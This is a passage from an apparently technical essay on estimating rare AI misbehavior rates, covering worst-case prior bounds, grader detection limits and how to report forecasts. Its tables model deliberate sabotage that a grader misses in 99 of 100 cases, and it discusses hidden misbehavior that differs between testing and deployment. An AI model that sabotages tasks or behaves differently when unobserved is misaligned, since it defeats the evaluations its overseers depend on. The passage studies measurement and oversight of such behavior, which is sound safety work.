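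To avoid choosing a full prior, an analyst can state a few beliefs, consider every prior compatible with them and report the least favorable answer as a bound. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The link between the seasons is a belief rather than a factor. The analyst is 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The analyst is also 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios.

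After 200 summer scenarios with no failures, the guaranteed confidence that the car's summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because the stated beliefs limit what it can show. This limit is attractive for AI, since no number of clean tests could produce near-certainty about deployment. But the method requires a belief that deployment is no worse than testing, which hidden misbehavior puts in doubt. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car's software fixed and leave software changes to future work.

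Bounds can also become useless once a misbehavior is observed. Suppose an analyst states only that they are 90% sure a misbehavior rate is at most 1 in 100,000. One compatible prior puts the whole 90% on a rate of exactly zero. A single misbehavior rules out that rate, so the guaranteed confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 falls to zero. If the analyst adds that the 90% lies above 1 in a million, the guaranteed confidence after 3 misbehaviors in 100,000 turns is still only 15%, compared with 99.7% in the base example.

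The same problem arises in research on self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) includes a case where the worst prior leaves zero confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives an example with two failures where, under one set of conditions, confidence stays at zero no matter how much driving follows. When the analyst is unsure which kinds of failure occurred, this paper uses the lowest confidence across all the possibilities. An AI developer with an unreliable grader would also have to use the lowest value.

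The next table compares the approaches for sabotage, again with no failures in 1,000 lab trials. It shows the chance that the deployment rate is above 1 in 10,000, both before deployment and after 100,000 real tasks in which the grader finds no sabotage. The bound assumes 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

| Approach | Before deployment | Grader catches everything | Grader catches 1 in 100 |
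|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled with common categories | 1 in 66,000 | below 1 in a million | 1 in 76,000 |
| Mixture, 10% unrelated | 0.6% | below 1 in a million | 0.4% |
| Separate group | 6% | below 1 in a million | 4% |
| Worst-case bound | 10% | 1 in 70,000 | 9% |

In deployment, 100,000 clean tasks settle the question under every approach if the grader can detect the behavior, but they barely change any of the answers if it misses 99 cases in 100. All three alternatives to pooling avoid its false confidence, but none provides information about behavior that neither the tests nor the grader can detect. To learn more, the developer would have to measure how often the grader catches deliberate, well-hidden sabotage, for example by planting some.

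### What to report

A developer who publishes a forecast of this kind should show the prior and the posterior side by side, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from deployment data.

| Quantity | Before field data | After 3 in 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Median rate per 100,000 (95% interval) | 6.0 (0.8 to 43) | 3.3 (1.2 to 7.7) |
| Chance above 1 in 10,000 | 31% | 0.3% |
| Same chance from field data alone | none | 0.3% |
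| Typical factor at which the chance reaches 5% | about 1/3,100 | about 1/60 |

The last row is for a developer who would act if the chance exceeded 5%. Before release, the typical factor would have to be below about 1/3,100 for this developer to go ahead, and no published factor for Challenging Prompts is that small. If the factor were 1/1,000, τ would have to be below 0.28, and only the violence category has varied so little. After the three events, the decision changes only if the typical factor is about 1/60 or more, which is larger than the average for any of the seven categories. So readers who disagree about the exact factor can still agree on the decision.

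Reporting a probability is also more useful here than comparing a single estimate with a limit. Luettgau and colleagues point out that with a limit of 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. From the flip point, readers can also see how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision.

Software can automate part of the sensitivity check. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) describes a method that raises the prior or the likelihood to a power close to 1 and measures how much the posterior changes. In the base example, raising the prior on the log factor to the power 0.8 widens τ from 1 to 1.12 and changes the chance before release only from 31% to 32%. But power-scaling never moves the center of a normal prior, so it would miss the assumption that matters most. According to the paper, finding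 no sensitivity also doesn't prove there is none.

In its draft guidance, FDA asks drug companies for most of the information that an AI forecast should include. They should describe every outside source, including those they left out and why, and explain how they avoided picking favorable ones. They should also express the prior's influence as an equivalent number of patients. For misbehavior, the natural unit is events, and the prior in the base forecast counts for about one event, compared with three from deployment. FDA also wants simulations of what happens when the prior conflicts with the data, and repeat analyses with other reasonable priors. The guidance is a draft and is not binding even on drug companies, but AI developers could adopt these practices voluntarily.

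Before release, a developer should register its forecast as a full probability distribution and fix the categories, the grader, the dates of the field sample and the scoring rule. Williams and colleagues kept the categories, dates and scoring rule unchanged when they revised their forecasts, so outsiders can see what each revision changed. But they registered only single numbers, so nobody can check whether their uncertainty was realistic.

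One outcome is weak evidence of whether the distribution was right. In the base example, a count of 3 had a probability of 9.7% with τ = 0.3, 8.8% with τ = 1 and 5.8% with τ = 2. A developer would need to score forecasts for many categories and several releases to learn which spread to use, and should publish the misses along with the successes.
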